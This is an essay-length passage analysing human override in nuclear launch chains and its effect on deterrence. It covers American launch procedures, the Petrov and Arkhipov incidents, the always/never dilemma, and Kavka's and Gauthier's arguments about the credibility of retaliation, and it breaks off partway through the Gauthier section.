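# Human override of nuclear launch decisions and its effect on deterrence

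## Nuclear deterrence and the people in the launch chain

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by making the adversary expect to lose more than it would gain. Nuclear states chiefly threaten retaliation, which is a nuclear attack in response to one that has really happened. Carrying out that threat requires a launch chain, the people and machines between a warning sensor and a fired weapon. At several points in the chain, a person has to act before anything fires. People in those positions have sometimes doubted a warning or withheld consent, and may have prevented a war by doing so. Whether a state should protect such refusals, reward them or build machines that leave no room for them depends on how deterrence works and on where in the chain the people are.

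### Deterrence by retaliation

A potential attacker weighs what it expects to gain by attacking (G) against what it would lose if the victim retaliated (C), multiplied by the probability it assigns to retaliation (p). Attacking looks worthwhile only if G is greater than p × C. If the loss is a hundred times the gain, any p above one in a hundred is enough to deter. Nobody can put real numbers on G and C for a nuclear war, but the inequality shows that deterrence depends on the adversary's belief about retaliation rather than the actual chance of it. An adversary might attack a state that was certain to retaliate because it doubted that state's resolve, or be deterred by a state that, unknown to anyone else, could not retaliate. Strategists call p the credibility of the threat, and why an adversary should believe the threat is a separate question.

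A state can retaliate only if some of its weapons survive a first strike, a large nuclear attack meant to destroy its ability to retaliate. The United States spreads its weapons over bombers, missiles in silos and missiles on submarines. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on strategic forces cites the Pentagon's judgement that the submarines are the hardest of the three to destroy. The United States has 14 of these submarines. With two in overhaul, the other 12 carried around 1,000 warheads, as counted under New START, the US-Russian arms treaty that expired in February 2026. Mutual assured destruction is the situation in which each of two hostile states can destroy the other's society even after absorbing a first strike.

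Crisis stability is a situation in which neither side gains by striking first, even when war seems likely. Forces that can survive a first strike help to produce it. A leader who expects to lose most of his missiles by waiting has a reason to fire them early. His adversary can work this out, and so has a reason to fire even earlier. If the leader's missiles would survive an attack, he loses much less by waiting.

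Surviving weapons are of little use, though, if nobody survives to order their launch. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman missile officer in the early 1970s who later studied nuclear command and campaigned for abolition, made this argument for decades. In *Loose cannons*, Blair (2020) argued that American submarines could wait at sea for months, but that the network that commands them would probably collapse within minutes or hours of a first strike, and that a few dozen warheads would be enough to cause this. Blair (2014) also described declassified government studies, obtained by the journalist Eric Schlosser, which all found that a small number of Soviet weapons could cut off the American leadership. In *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, James Winnefeld (2019), a retired admiral who once ran North America's missile warning command, also argues that even a small strike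 could threaten the command system.

American governments met the danger in two ways. Presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan gave senior officers advance authority to launch if an attack cut those officers off from Washington. Blair reports that Bill Clinton quietly rolled back this arrangement around 1993. The United States also prepared for launch under attack, which means launching on evidence of incoming missiles, before they land. (Blair and many others call this "launch on warning".) It resembles retaliation, but no warhead has exploded yet, and the evidence of an attack comes entirely from sensors. If the sensors are wrong, the launch is first use, the term for any use of a nuclear weapon before the other side has used one. First use can involve a single weapon on a battlefield, but a mistaken launch under attack could involve hundreds.

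Blair remembered practising launch under attack until he knew it by heart, and by 1979 the option was in the American war plan. That autumn William Odom, an officer on the White House staff, objected in a memorandum published by the National Security Archive (2019) that the warning systems were "just not good enough" and that the American missiles would hit empty Soviet silos anyway.

### From the sensor to the order

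In the American launch chain, which is the best documented, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. He may take advice, but he needs nobody's agreement, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule him, according to the Congressional Research Service. Knight-Boyle, in *All the King's Weapons*, a 2025 study for the Federation of American Scientists, traces this "sole authority" to a 1948 National Security Council decision and finds that it rests largely on policy tradition, supported by the president's constitutional role as commander in chief.

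In Blair's timeline for a Russian attack with land-based missiles, which take about half an hour to arrive, infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines within a minute of launch. Warning officers in Colorado and Nebraska then have roughly three minutes, until about the fourth minute after launch, to report no, medium or high confidence that North America is under threat. Blair reports that in the two most frightening false alarms of the Cold War, the crews took eight minutes to cancel the alarm and immediately lost their posts for being slow.

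The warning system compares two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on nuclear command and control describes this practice under its official name, "dual phenomenology". The rule is a sound guard against a single faulty instrument, but the president has little time to wait for the second source. Ground radars do not detect the missiles until ten to fifteen minutes after launch. On Blair's timeline, the president joins an emergency conference between the fourth and the ninth minute, hears a briefing of about a minute, and must choose by about the seventeenth. The radar evidence therefore arrives while he is already deliberating, and Knight-Boyle points out that he could order a launch before it does.

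The conference is supposed to include the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other senior figures, but they may miss the call. Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, wrote that during exercises and real missile alerts in the previous decade, the notification often failed to reach key advisers in time. On some occasions none joined, which left the president alone with the head of Strategic Command, the military headquarters for nuclear forces. Estimates of the president's thinking time range from about six minutes to just under ten. Missiles launched from submarines near the coast would arrive in half the time, which may leave the president no time to decide.

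The president can choose a prepared option from the briefcase that a military aide carries or, if time permits, ask for a new plan. Formally, he can always wait, but General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, thought the procedure served to "drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch under attack". Officers call this pressure "jamming" the president.

Once the president has chosen, he reads out a code from a card known as the biscuit. This code proves his identity but doesn't unlock the weapons, because the military holds the codes that do. The Pentagon's command centre then sends a message, reportedly about 150 characters long, containing the war plan, the launch time, the unlock codes and a code that crews can use to authenticate the order.

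Who receives the launch message matters a good deal for human override, in which a person in the launch chain stops or withholds a step that procedure, an order or a machine calls for. The Congressional Research Service describes Strategic Command as implementing the order, which would put a four-star general between the president and the weapons. According to Blair, the message goes straight to the crews and reaches Strategic Command at the same moment. A general who objected could try to send a cancellation, but it would almost certainly arrive too late. Knight-Boyle's more detailed reconstruction matches Blair's account. If they are right, the last people able to stop the launch of a land-based missile are junior officers in an underground capsule.

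First use follows the same steps, usually without the deadline. Robert Kehler, another former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that if he had received an unexpected order, he would have stopped and asked the president what was happening. Officers may refuse an illegal order, though what would make a launch order illegal is disputed.

### The crews and their votes

Minuteman missiles are grouped in squadrons of fifty, each with five launch centres. Two officers are on duty in each centre. When an order arrives, they compare its code with one from their safe, enter the war plan, unlock the missiles and turn their launch keys together. The key switches are 12 feet apart, too far for one person to reach both, according to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*, written for a preserved launch site in South Dakota.

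When a crew turns its keys, it sends a vote to launch, and the missiles fire when votes arrive from two separate crews. Wiese, in *The myth of the big red button*, an article for an Air Force missile wing, quotes the officer in charge of the wing's codes, who explains that the rule prevents one crew from starting a war alone and lets several crews override one that tries to inhibit an authorised launch. A single dissenter therefore prevents only his own launch centre from voting.

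Knight-Boyle puts the limit higher, saying that six of the ten officers could refuse and the squadron would still fire. That holds if the six make up three complete crews. But four refusers are enough to block the vote if they are in four different centres, because each also stops a willing partner from voting. Suppose every officer independently had a 30 per cent chance of refusing. Each crew would then have a 49 per cent chance of voting to launch (0.7 × 0.7), and the chance of at least two of the five crews doing so would be about 80 per cent. With a 10 per cent chance of refusal, it would be above 99 per cent. The assumption of independence is weak, because ten officers who receive the same strange order on a quiet day have the same reason to doubt it, so refusals would probably cluster. Even if all ten refused, they might not prevent a launch, since Wiese's officers explain that an airborne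 command post can launch the missiles by radio.

A lone dissenter has more power to stop a launch on a submarine. A launch there reportedly requires four people, including the captain, and Knight-Boyle mentions no other submarine whose crew could vote in their place. Bombers take about eight hours to reach their targets and, unlike missiles, can turn back.

The Air Force tries to make refusal unlikely. Its Personnel Reliability Program removes people who seem prone to launch without orders and, Wiese reports, people who seem less likely to turn their keys when ordered. At the end of his training, Blair signed a document stating that he was willing to fire without reservation. A typical officer of his time went through hundreds of mock launches over a few years of duty. The National Park Service's *Minuteman Missle*, a history of the South Dakota missile fields, describes simulator sessions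 scored out of five, extra training for anyone who scored below four, and random inspections of combat crews.

All of this measures whether officers can carry out the procedure. An officer in a simulator knows that no missile will launch, so even a perfect score doesn't show what he would do with a real order. The closest thing to a real test in Blair's account came one night in October 1973, during the Arab-Israeli war, when an alert message told his crew to prepare to fire. They took out the keys and codes, strapped themselves into their chairs and waited for an order that never came. Their compliance is some evidence that they would have fired, but preparing to fire is a much smaller step than firing.

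Other states arrange the chain differently. In Russia the president gives the order, but the defence minister and the chief of the general staff also have nuclear briefcases, and it is unclear from public accounts whether an order needs more than one briefcase. Russia also reportedly has a system, "Dead Hand", for retaliating if its leaders are dead. Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines. Only the prime minister can authorise their use, and he or she leaves a handwritten letter in each submarine's safe with instructions for the commander in case an attack has destroyed the government.

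### The four outcomes of a warning

A warning of attack is either real or false, and the president either launches at once or does not. Winnefeld sets out the combinations:

| | The attack is real | The warning is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Immediate launch** | A nuclear exchange, with the attack answered | A nuclear war begun by mistake |
| **No launch** | An attack that goes unanswered | A close call |

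He regards two of the four as preventable disasters: the mistaken war and the unanswered attack. A launch on a false warning cannot be reversed once the missiles leave, but a president who holds back during a real attack may still retaliate afterwards with whatever survives. How bad an unanswered attack would be depends on how much would survive, and opinion on that has shifted since the 1970s. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) cites simulations from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds of Minuteman missiles survive a first strike in their silos. The command system remains more vulnerable than the missiles.

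The United States received several false warnings of nuclear attack during the Cold War and has never received a real one. A president who launched in response to any of them would have started a nuclear war over an attack that had not happened. This record is a strong reason to distrust warnings, but it is a poorer guide to the effects of a policy of ignoring them, because adversaries may have held back from attacking because they expected retaliation.

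Winnefeld proposes another option, "decide under attack", in which the president could order a response that begins a few hours later unless he cancels it. The order would stand if a real attack killed him, and he would cancel it if the warning proved false. Adversaries would have to know of the option for it to deter them. The remaining risk, which Winnefeld thinks is minuscule, is that a false warning coincides with the loss of the president or his communications before he can cancel. Falcone and colleagues, who support the plan, concede that an attacker able to fake signals on several sensors and then cut communications could cause this deliberately. Defenders of the present arrangement answer that a president can already wait, that he would be unlikely to mistake ambiguous data for an all-out attack, and that having both prompt and delayed options strengthens deterrence.

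### Always and never

The political scientist Peter Feaver gave the underlying conflict its usual name, the always/never dilemma. Nuclear weapons should always work when the proper authority orders their use, and should never go off by accident or without such an order. The Air Force calls these two demands "positive control" and "nuclear surety". Measures that strengthen one tend to weaken the other.

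The number of crew votes required to launch affects both the chance that a valid order succeeds and the risk of an unauthorised launch. Assuming, as before, that each officer has a 30 per cent chance of refusing a valid order, a squadron that needed only one vote would carry out the order about 97 per cent of the time, but any two officers in the same capsule could start a war. If all five votes were required, an unauthorised launch would take ten conspirators, but a valid order would succeed less than 3 per cent of the time. The actual rule requires two votes, which strongly favours carrying out valid orders over preventing unauthorised launches.

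Until 1977, according to Blair (2015), the code that unlocked Minuteman missiles was eight zeros, already set on the panel in front of the crew. The Air Force told Congress that no such code had ever enabled a launch. The documents support Blair's account. He quotes a 1973 manual that has the switches at zero, a launch checklist with no step for entering a code, and the 1978 edition, which includes that step. According to Strategic Air Command's own history, the command made the change because it wanted to let one officer sleep on duty, and first had to remove the crew's ability to launch without a code from outside.

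Votes, keys and codes test whether a launch order comes from the right person. If a president believes a false warning and orders a launch, the order will pass those tests, and the crews will receive an authentic order to start a nuclear war by mistake. Protection against this comes mostly from people higher up who judge the warning before it leads to an order. In 1983, for example, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov reported an apparent American missile attack as a false alarm. But people with that freedom might also dismiss a real warning, and an adversary planning a first strike could count on that.

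## What counts as a human override

A human override occurs when a person stops or withholds a step in the launch chain. That person might be a warning officer who dismisses a satellite alarm, or an officer who refuses to retaliate after a city has been destroyed. People who argue about override often take an example of one and draw conclusions about the other, so it helps to divide override into four acts.

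| Act | What it stops | What the person knows |
|---|---|---|
| **Judging a warning false** | A confirmed report of attack, which might lead to a launch order | What the sensors show, but not whether an attack is under way |
| **Withholding a required consent** | The use of a weapon that nobody may fire without that person's agreement | The local situation, which may not include whether war has begun |
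| **Refusing a valid order to launch first** | That person's part in starting a nuclear war | That the order is authentic and, if well informed, that no nuclear attack has happened |
| **Refusing a valid order to retaliate** | That person's part in answering a real attack | That the order is authentic and that the attack has happened |

An officer who judges a warning false does so before anyone has ordered a launch, so he is not disobeying a launch order. He may be rejecting a machine's warning, or breaking a rule that requires him to report whatever the machine shows. An officer judging a warning can dismiss a real attack or accept a false alarm.

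Consent here means agreement that a person may withhold under the rules. Almost anyone needed to carry out a launch can physically block it. A Minuteman officer can decline to turn his key, but he would be disobeying an order, because his duty is to turn it when he receives a valid one. If the rules require an officer's consent to fire, he is using a power the state gave him when he refuses.

A person who refuses an authentic launch order may not know whether they are refusing to launch first or refusing to retaliate. A crew in an underground capsule could not tell from an American launch message, as publicly described, whether the president was starting a war or answering an attack. In the 1970s the Air Force discharged Harold Hering, a trainee missile officer, after he asked how he could know an order was legitimate.

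An order to launch under attack is even harder to classify, because it is retaliation if the missiles are real and first use if they are not. Such cases are best classified by what was actually happening, with the officer's belief recorded separately. An officer who refused to fire on a false warning would therefore count as having refused to start a nuclear war, even if he believed he was refusing to retaliate.

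Dismissing a warning, refusing to retaliate and refusing to launch first have different effects on deterrence. Suppose a state would certainly launch if its officers confirmed a real attack, but there is a 20 per cent chance that they wrongly dismiss the warning. If the state has a 90 per cent chance of being able to retaliate afterwards with its surviving weapons, the attack goes unanswered only 2 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.1). If that chance is 50 per cent, the attack goes unanswered 10 per cent of the time. Suppose instead that the officers believe the warning but there is a 20 per cent chance that they refuse to retaliate at all. The attack then goes unanswered at least 20 per cent of the time, however many weapons survive. Refusals to launch first would not reduce the chance of retaliation, provided that the officers could tell which order they had received. These figures are invented,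 and an adversary's estimate of the chance of retaliation could differ from the actual chance, especially if the adversary took a case of one act as evidence of another.

### Stanislav Petrov's false alarm

The best-known override began shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983 in Serpukhov-15, a bunker south of Moscow where Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the crew monitoring Soviet early-warning satellites. Earlier that month Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board, and Soviet leaders feared that a NATO exercise planned for the autumn might be cover for an invasion.

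Soviet ground radars could give the leadership perhaps 15 minutes' warning of an attack. The Soviet Union had that year brought its satellites into the command system to extend the warning towards 30 minutes (Forden, Podvig and Postol, *False alarm, nuclear danger*, 2000). Petrov had worked on the satellite system since it began in the 1970s. He thought that the government had rushed it into service and that it was still "raw", he told the Washington Post (*I Had A Funny Feeling In My Gut*, 1999).

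A siren sounded and a red panel lit up with the word for "launch". The computer gave the alert its highest grade of reliability. About a minute later the siren went off again for a second missile, then a third, a fourth and a fifth, and the display changed from "launch" to "missile strike". Petrov remembered that he and his crew spent the first 15 seconds in shock. A report of a single missile did not usually go straight to the general staff, the high command of the Soviet military. This time the launches came so quickly that the system sent the alert there automatically before Petrov could judge it.

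Petrov made up his mind in less than five minutes. His main reason was the small number of missiles. His superiors had told him many times that an American attack would be massive, and five missiles could do little damage to the Soviet Union. He also knew the system had flaws. In another interview thirty years after the event, for the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, he added that the strength of the alert had made him suspicious. A target had to pass 28 or 29 checks before the computer confirmed it, and he doubted that a real one could have passed them all in those conditions.

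The radars showed nothing either, but this was weaker evidence than it sounds, because they could not detect missiles beyond the horizon and would have picked up a real attack some minutes later than the satellites. If they gave 15 minutes' warning of a half-hour flight, Petrov should have expected a blank radar screen in the fifth minute whether or not the attack was real. The BBC describes a group of operators who also watched the American missile fields and told him they had registered no launch, and *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) mentions that no telescope had confirmed one. The operators' report should have counted for more than the blank radar screens, but Soviet protocol treated them as a support service and required the duty officer to rely on the computer.

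Accounts of what Petrov did next conflict. The BBC states that he decided not to report the launches to his superiors, but the same article also states that he phoned the duty officer at army headquarters and reported a malfunction. He told the Washington Post much the same about the call. He therefore probably did not withhold the information. His superiors already had the alert, and he told them it was false. When nothing had exploded after 23 minutes, he knew he had been right. In 2013, he said the odds of his being right had been 50-50.

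Forden and colleagues later worked out a likely cause. The satellite on watch, the main American missile field in Montana and the sun had lined up, which can happen near the autumn equinox. High clouds over Montana could then have reflected sunlight into sensors designed to detect the heat of a rocket. The next year the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite that watched the same fields from a different angle, and engineers rewrote the program meant to filter out such reflections. This is useful support for the story, since most of what is known about Petrov's reasoning comes from Petrov. The historian Sergey Radchenko called the evidence for the episode "a little bit unreliable" in Meduza's *Closer now than ever* (2024), an interview about nuclear risk.

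Petrov's superiors praised him at first. Investigators then pressed him on why he had not written everything down during the alarm, and he answered that he didn't have a third hand. He believed they wanted a scapegoat, because blaming an officer was easier than admitting that the system had flaws. The Washington Post reported that he was neither punished nor rewarded, while the BBC mentions an official reprimand for mistakes in the logbook. He kept quiet for ten years, and later received prizes from abroad.

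Petrov's act was a clear case of judging a warning false. The warning system's alert required him to report an attack, but he reported a false alarm instead. He was not refusing a launch order, because he had not received one.

### Whether his report prevented a launch

Petrov could neither launch a missile nor stop anyone else from launching one. He reported to the headquarters of the warning system, which reported to the general staff, which would have consulted the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov. The BBC nonetheless presents a Soviet counter-attack as almost certain had Petrov confirmed the alarm. Roggeveen, an analyst at the Lowy Institute in Australia, points out that Soviet leaders would presumably have wanted more than one source of evidence, but would also have believed they had only minutes to decide.

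Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, thinks there would have been no launch. "Nobody would've pressed the button," he told Korducki. False alarms were fairly common, and the officers above Petrov had procedures for checking them. If they had all believed this one, the leadership would first have issued a preliminary command, which only made it possible to transmit a launch order. Podvig says the decision to fire would have come after direct evidence of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

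Nielsen (2021), in *Silo-based nuclear missiles are better than their reputation*, describes Podvig's account of why Soviet leaders did not want to decide on a launch under extreme time pressure. They expected to lose many missiles to an American first strike, but their largest missiles carried so many warheads that a few survivors could devastate American cities. A state with that plan has little reason to fire on a warning. Nielsen concludes that Petrov did not save the world, because he could have done so only if the Soviet Union had been prepared to launch before any missiles landed.

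Blair believed that the Soviet Union had followed the United States in adopting a policy of launching on evidence from satellites and radars. The AI Incident Database, a catalogue of failures in automated systems, quotes him as saying that the whole Soviet system in 1983 was "on hair-trigger alert" and ready to retaliate very quickly.

The disagreement about Petrov is therefore mostly about Soviet launch policy. Some invented numbers illustrate how much the risk of a launch depended on that policy. Suppose Petrov had confirmed the attack, and that the air defence command, the general staff and the political leadership each had a one in four chance of believing him. If they judged independently, the chance of all three believing the alarm would have been about 1.6 per cent. But officers are more likely to believe in an attack if they hear that everyone below them has confirmed it. If the air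 defence command's belief raised the chance at each later stage to three in four, the total would have been about 14 per cent. That would also have been the chance of a launch if the Soviet Union would have launched once all three believed the alarm. If it would have waited for explosions, the chance of a launch was close to zero whatever Petrov said.

Podvig's description of the Soviet procedure deserves more weight than the general assumption that both superpowers worked in the same way, because it is more specific. But he was less certain in 2000, when he and his co-authors wrote that it was unclear who had authority to launch in 1983 and called the incident "all but disastrous". Whether or not his description is right, Petrov gave his superiors a reason to disbelieve an alarm that had already reached them, and so made a higher state of alert less likely. Podvig thinks this took courage,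 given how proud the Soviet military was of a system in which computers assessed the evidence.

### Vasili Arkhipov and submarine B-59

The story of Vasili Arkhipov comes from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, and the evidence for it is much weaker. Four Soviet diesel submarines sailed for Cuba that month, each carrying 22 torpedoes, one with a nuclear warhead about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The US Navy didn't know about the warheads. On 27 October, American ships caught up with one of the submarines, B-59, and dropped practice depth charges the size of hand grenades to signal that it should surface. Washington had told Moscow what the signal meant, but the submarine captains later said they never received the message (National Security Archive, 2012).

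In the popular version, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, concluded that war had begun and ordered his men to prepare the nuclear torpedo. According to Peace News, he could fire it only if the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, both agreed. The National Interest's *Exposed* adds that two officers' approval would normally have been enough, and that Arkhipov's was needed only because he happened to be on board. Arkhipov refused. Sherwin, in *The Cuban Missile Crisis Revisited*, concludes that the world escaped nuclear war by chance, because Arkhipov was on that submarine.

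Most of this comes from Vadim Orlov, who led a radio interception team on B-59. His recollections appeared in a book by the Russian journalist Alexander Mozgovoi, and the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)* gives them in English. Orlov describes temperatures of 45 to 50 degrees in most compartments, air so bad that men fainted one after another, and about four hours of explosions against the hull. In his account, Savitsky, exhausted and unable to reach Moscow, summoned the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo and ordered him to ready it. "We will die, but we will sink them all," he shouted.

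In Orlov's account, Savitsky then controlled his anger and, after consulting Arkhipov and Maslennikov, decided to surface. Orlov describes no vote, refusal or veto.

Ryurik Ketov, who commanded one of the other submarines, gave a different account in a 2012 interview summarised by the National Security Archive (2022), placing the crisis after B-59 had surfaced. American aircraft flew low over the submarine with searchlights on and guns firing, and Savitsky, who had just climbed to the conning tower, thought he was under attack. He called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but he couldn't get below quickly because a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and not attacking. He called Savitsky back and calmed him down, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

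The two versions differ in what anyone on board could have known. Underwater, with no radio contact, Arkhipov could only have argued that the explosions might not mean war. On the tower, he could see the American ships and planes. Neither Orlov nor Ketov saw what happened between the two men there, and Ketov was not on the submarine.

Arkhipov witnessed the incident and described it in a 1997 talk, *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, his only known public statement on the subject. He recalled the searchlights and more than 300 rounds of cannon fire. He said that the captain could have instinctively ordered a dive, and that once the submarine was under water nobody would have asked whether the aircraft had been firing at it or merely near it. "That is war," he said. But he presented this only as something that might have happened. By his account, the light blinded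 and shocked the captain so badly that he could give no orders, and by the time he could see again, it was clear that the aircraft was firing past the submarine. Arkhipov did not claim to have calmed him or to have refused him anything.

The National Security Archive treats the talk as implicit confirmation that Savitsky might have used the torpedo. That reading is plausible, because Arkhipov plainly resented the 1995 newspaper article that had revealed the story and was trying to give an official version, but it relies heavily on inference. A report drafted by the submarine commanders in December 1962, probably with Arkhipov as main author, does not mention any such incident on B-59. Radchenko hoped that Russian files declassified around 2022 would settle the matter but found nothing on it, though he accepts that a report from the submarine may still exist. He told Meduza that the evidence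 was "all oral history" and not particularly convincing.

According to Burr and Blanton (2002), in *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the other submarine commanders did not believe that Savitsky would have given such an order. Their disbelief is some evidence, since they knew him, but they also had a reputation to protect, and the National Security Archive reports that the commanders tried to suppress the story for almost 40 years. One of them, Ketov, later said that the order was real. Drent (2003), in *Confrontation in the Sargasso Sea*, advises some caution about all the submariners' memories, which were forty years old when the books about them appeared and contain some far-fetched elements.

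It isn't clear whose consent was needed to fire the torpedo. Mozgovoi wrote that the captains could use it only on a special order from the minister of defence. The National Security Archive reports oral instructions that let them fire if an American attack holed the hull. Drent found both rules in a book by Peter Huchthausen, a retired American naval officer. He thought Mozgovoi's version more credible, partly because Huchthausen had presented the oral instructions in imagined dialogue. The Maritime Executive describes a designated officer who slept beside each nuclear torpedo and alone carried the keys needed to load it.

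Something similar reportedly happened on another of the submarines, B-130. Burr and Blanton retell Huchthausen's account, in which the captain, Nikolai Shumkov, ordered his crew to prepare the torpedoes, including the nuclear one, to impress the political officer. The officer responsible for the warhead told him that nobody could arm it without permission from headquarters. Shumkov then told his subordinates that he did not intend to use it, because the explosion would have destroyed the submarine. If this is accurate, the weapons officer on B-130 came closer to withholding a required consent than Arkhipov did in any account by a fellow submariner. It also shows that an order to prepare a torpedo did not amount to an order to fire it.

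A launch from B-59 would still have been extremely dangerous. American aircraft carriers in the area had nuclear depth charges, and Burr and Blanton expect that the United States would have responded with nuclear weapons. It is harder to say whether the exchange would have spread beyond the sea. Radchenko thinks it very unlikely that either Kennedy or Khrushchev would have ordered a pre-emptive nuclear strike. Orlov was more afraid of an accident among exhausted men and failing machinery than of an unauthorised launch.

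Arkhipov's classification therefore depends on the account. In the popular account, he withheld consent that was required. In Ketov's account, which is more detailed but second-hand, he acted more like Petrov, judging that an apparent attack was not one and telling the man who was about to act on it. He did not refuse a valid order from Moscow in either account, because Moscow had not sent one.

### What neither man refused to do

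Neither Petrov nor Arkhipov had to choose whether to take part in a nuclear war, though both are sometimes held up as people who would refuse. Nobody attacked the Soviet Union with nuclear weapons in 1962 or 1983, so neither man was ordered to answer a real attack. If Savitsky had fired his nuclear torpedo in 1962, it would have been first use.

Petrov's reasons also depended on the attack looking false. If his screens had shown hundreds of missiles and the radars had confirmed them a few minutes later, he would have lost his main grounds for doubt. He might still have called it a malfunction, out of horror at what would follow, but nothing he did in 1983 is evidence that he would have. Similarly, in Ketov's account, Arkhipov calmed his captain because he could see that the Americans were not attacking. Arkhipov said in 1997 that a submarine that dived under fire would have considered itself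 at war, and he did not suggest that he would then have opposed firing the torpedo.

An adversary who studied these cases could reasonably conclude that Soviet officers sometimes doubted ambiguous evidence, but would learn almost nothing about whether they would retaliate after a large attack, which would be far less ambiguous. Petrov might well have dismissed a small real attack, because five missiles aimed at the command system would have looked to him much like the five false ones. That would have been a mistaken judgement about a warning, and surviving Soviet commanders could still have retaliated once the warheads landed.

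### Whether an override takes a decision from the leaders

Critics can object that the decision Petrov made was not his to make. A country's leaders are supposed to decide how to respond to an attack, and they can only go by what their officers tell them. An officer who reports a malfunction when he thinks there is an even chance of a real attack has, in effect, decided for them. The BBC calls Petrov's conduct a breach of his instructions and says the safe course was to refer the matter to his superiors. Petrov knew that nobody could have corrected any mistake he made.

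Petrov's defenders can reply that the Soviet Union had put him there to use his judgment. Forden and colleagues say his centre's task was to validate the satellites' warnings before anyone passed them on, and the BBC, though it speaks of dereliction, also says that the decision rested with the duty officer. "That was my job," Petrov said. His superiors did not need him to relay the computer's alert, since the computer had already sent it to them. He also hid nothing from them. They knew what the satellites had detected, they seem to have been telephoning him for more information, and they were free to disbelieve him.

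I think this reply succeeds for an officer who reports what he honestly believes, including one who turns out to be wrong.

It is harder to reconcile with the even odds that Petrov remembered in 2013. American warning officers can report medium confidence and let their superiors weigh the uncertainty, whereas Petrov reported a malfunction. He may have felt surer that night than he did thirty years later. But if he left out his doubts because he feared what the leadership would do with them, he was trying to control his superiors' decision rather than inform it, and the objection has some merit.

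The reply would fail for an officer who believed that an attack was real but reported a malfunction to prevent retaliation, because concealing an attack is not part of a warning officer's job. It also fails for a launch crew member who refuses an authentic order, because the crew's job is to check that an order is authentic and then carry it out. That crew member needs some other defence, legal or moral.

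The objection hardly applies to Arkhipov. If the rules required his consent, he was entitled to withhold it. If only the minister of defence could release the torpedo, the captain, Savitsky, was about to exceed his authority, and Arkhipov was protecting Moscow's. Arkhipov interfered with Savitsky's decision only if the captain was free to fire when he believed he was under attack. Even then, in Ketov's account, he did so by pointing out what the American ships were actually doing.

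## Why a threat to retaliate can be hard to believe

A crew member who refuses to retaliate after a real attack can argue that his state's threat was meant to prevent the attack and has already failed. Firing would not bring back the dead, and it would kill millions of people in the attacking country, most of whom had no say in the attack. It might also provoke the enemy into using its remaining weapons.

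The president who gives the order faces the same question. If he has no good answer, an adversary can work this out beforehand, conclude that he would never give the order, and so not be deterred by the threat. The argument for this credibility problem assumes that leaders do what seems best to them at the time, that retaliating after a nuclear attack would do more harm than good, and that adversaries know both of these things. The philosopher Anthony Kenny argued in *The Logic of Deterrence* that a country that had suffered a nuclear attack would not even serve its own interests by retaliating.

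### Kavka's paradoxes

The philosopher Gregory Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, treated the problem as a moral one. He imagined a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. The threat will very likely work if the nation means it, but the enemy would probably find out about a bluff. The retaliation would do about as much harm as the attack, or less. If the attack came, the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate, because doing so would kill many millions of innocent people and might add enough fallout to destroy the human race. Kavka called any case with these features a "special deterrent situation".

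Kavka also assumed that when an enormous amount of harm and injustice is at stake, people should do whatever is most useful, provided that it carries at most a small risk of their doing something inherently evil. It follows that the nation should form the intention to retaliate, even though acting on it would be wrong. This conflicts with the common belief that intending to do something wrong is itself wrong. Kavka argued that an intention usually matters only because of the act it leads to, but an intention to retaliate also affects what the adversary does. If it deters an attack, the retaliation never happens.

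However, a leader who is both rational and good cannot form this intention, because he knows that when the time came he would have conclusive reasons not to retaliate. He could promise himself that he would do it, but he would not believe the promise. A vengeful leader could form the intention, so in this situation only a bad person can do the right thing. Kavka concluded that it might be right for the good leader to corrupt himself, perhaps through re-education that left him caring more about revenge than about innocent lives. It might also be wrong for a leader who was already vengeful to reform.

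One objection is that bluffing would be easier than becoming vengeful. Kavka replied that a leader could do both, by trying to become vengeful and bluffing in case he failed. But Kavka accepted that bluffing is usually promising, so few real situations would meet his definition. Nuclear deterrence might meet it if, as some strategists asserted, it works only when the defender really intends to retaliate.

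Some evidence suggests that a leader can bluff about nuclear retaliation without being found out. Denis Healey was Britain's defence secretary from 1964 to 1970 and would have decided whether to retaliate if the prime minister had been killed. According to a reader's comment on Wellerstein (2012), *The Heart of Deterrence*, which cites Peter Hennessy's book *The Prime Minister*, Healey later said that he would not have retaliated even after a nuclear attack on Britain. In exercises he gave the order anyway, so that the test would succeed and the deterrent would look credible. By contrast, James Callaghan, prime minister in the late 1970s, said he would have had no qualms about retaliating. If Healey's account is accurate, there was almost no chance that he would have retaliated, but Moscow may have thought the chance was much higher.

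Kavka also mentioned that a defender whose threat nobody believes can hand the decision to people known to be eager to punish an attack, or to a machine. The United States does a mild version of this when it removes missile officers who seem unlikely to turn their keys, but this makes only the crews more reliable. They still need an order, and a president with Healey's views would not give one.

### Gauthier's reply, and why he withdrew it

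David Gauthier, a theorist of rational choice, tried to solve the problem in a 1984 paper, *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality*. He set morality aside and asked whether a leader who cared only about his own aims could rationally retaliate. As MacIntosh (1991) summarises Gauthier's argument in *Retaliation Rationalized*, if intending to retaliate best serves a leader's aims, the intention is rational, and if the intention is rational, so is acting on it.

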